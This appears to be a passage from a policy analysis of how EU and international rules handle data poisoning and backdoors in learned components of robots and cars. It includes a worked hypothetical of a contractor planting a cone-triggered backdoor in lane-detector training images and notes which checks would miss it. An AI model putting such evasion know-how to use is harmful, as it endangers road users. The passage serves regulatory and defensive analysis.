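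A separate rule covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that includes some machine learning. Their control systems must not cause actions outside the defined task and movement space. A robot that ignores its instruction and picks up a trigger object would clearly break this rule, but it's debatable whether the rule covers a policy whose weights stay fixed after training. The rule also doesn't specify how a manufacturer should check for backdoors.

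### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Under Article 15(5), technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to model poisoning, which the Act defines as manipulation of pre-trained components.

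Both phrases leave room for argument. A developer could claim that a search for backdoors isn't appropriate because no reliable method exists. It is also unclear whether a contractor who poisons data while doing authorised work counts as an unauthorised third party, though a court might well decide that the contractor had no authority to sabotage the data.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars. EU vehicle approval law is listed in Section B of the Act's first annex, and only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 15, apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore overstates the Act's effect when it says the Act treats many driving components as high-risk and lists duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight. However, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new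 vehicle rules, so carmakers may later face a duty to address poisoning under those rules.

Machinery, including robots, used to be in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, moved machinery to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the effect will depend on what those requirements contain.

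They will cover AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, mainly those that are safety components of a machine. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure endangers people or property. For example, a learned policy might move an industrial arm while a separate conventional controller limits the arm's speed and stops it when someone comes close. The manufacturer could argue that the policy's failure endangers no one and that the policy therefore isn't a safety component. This would be reasonable for collisions, but not if the arm could pour the wrong chemical while staying within its speed limits.

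Article 15 will still apply directly to high-risk AI in some other products, such as surgical robots, because medical devices remain in Section A. From August 2028, their developers will also have to document the origin of their training data under Article 10. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the developer and suppliers of components, tools and services, covering the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule, but the rule exempts most suppliers who publish their work under a free and open-source licence. A developer who uses a free dataset may therefore be fully responsible for checking it, without any right to help from its publisher.

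*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards agency NIST, provides a common vocabulary for these attacks. It treats backdoor poisoning as a separate category and discusses defences and their limitations. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. It is useful here mainly because a developer whose threat analysis omits poisoning can't easily claim that the attack was unknown.

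### A poisoned dataset for a lane detector

Suppose a carmaker in the EU buys 3,626 labelled highway images to train a lane detector, and the seller's contractor has added two cones and a false lane boundary to 100 of them. The table lists what the documents require and, separately, the interpretation that would be needed to apply each duty to this dataset.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Explicit duty | Interpretation needed |
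|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Carmaker | Manage risks from suppliers (Regulation No. 155) | Someone who sells images is a relevant supplier |
| Threat analysis | Security team | Identify attack paths (ISO/SAE 21434) | Training data is part of the system to protect |
| Data checks | Detector's developer | Verify and validate the dataset (ISO/PAS 8800) | Checks must cover deliberate tampering |
| Testing | Developer and carmaker | Look for unknown hazardous situations (ISO 21448) | A trigger counts, although the scope excludes cyber threats |
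| Approval | Approval authority | Assess the carmaker's cybersecurity management (Regulation No. 155) | The assessment extends to data suppliers |
| Use on the road | Carmaker | Monitor, respond to and report attacks (Regulation No. 155) | Someone recognises the failure as an attack |

Of the duties in the table, only those under Regulation No. 155 are legally binding on their own, and none explicitly requires anyone to search a purchased dataset for a backdoor. The carmaker has the strongest responsibility because it must manage supplier risks and apply for approval. The seller's duties depend mostly on the contract.

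When a carmaker buys images, useful evidence would include a record of who collected, edited and labelled each one. A digital fingerprint of each file would show only that nobody changed it after delivery, so the carmaker would also need access to the seller's own records, preferably secured in the contract.

The data check is the most likely to find the attack. Reviewers who inspect about 160 randomly chosen images have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 altered ones. If the contractor altered only 20, they would need to inspect about 750 for the same chance. A carmaker could inspect either number. Reviewers would also have to recognise that a bent boundary beside two cones is suspicious, so they should compare every label with the visible lane.

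Inspecting the dataset would miss the correct-label version of the attack unless reviewers looked at the shrunken images that reach the network. A general duty to verify the dataset doesn't make the need for this check obvious. Reviewing every original image wouldn't detect the attack, even though evidence that reviewers had approved them all would look impressive in a safety case.

Testing would probably miss the backdoor unless the test scenes included the same arrangement of cones. The approval authority is even less likely to find it, because it mainly assesses the carmaker's processes and a sample of its security measures. It could ask for the supplier records and the results of the data check, but it wouldn't normally inspect the images itself.

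If a poisoned detector made a car swerve beside two cones, monitoring might reveal the problem. In the United States, a federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but a crash report doesn't identify a poisoned dataset as the cause. Investigators would need the camera images from the crash, the exact version of the training data and the supplier records. Without them, engineers might conclude that the detector had been trained on too few pictures of cones, add more and never discover the attack.
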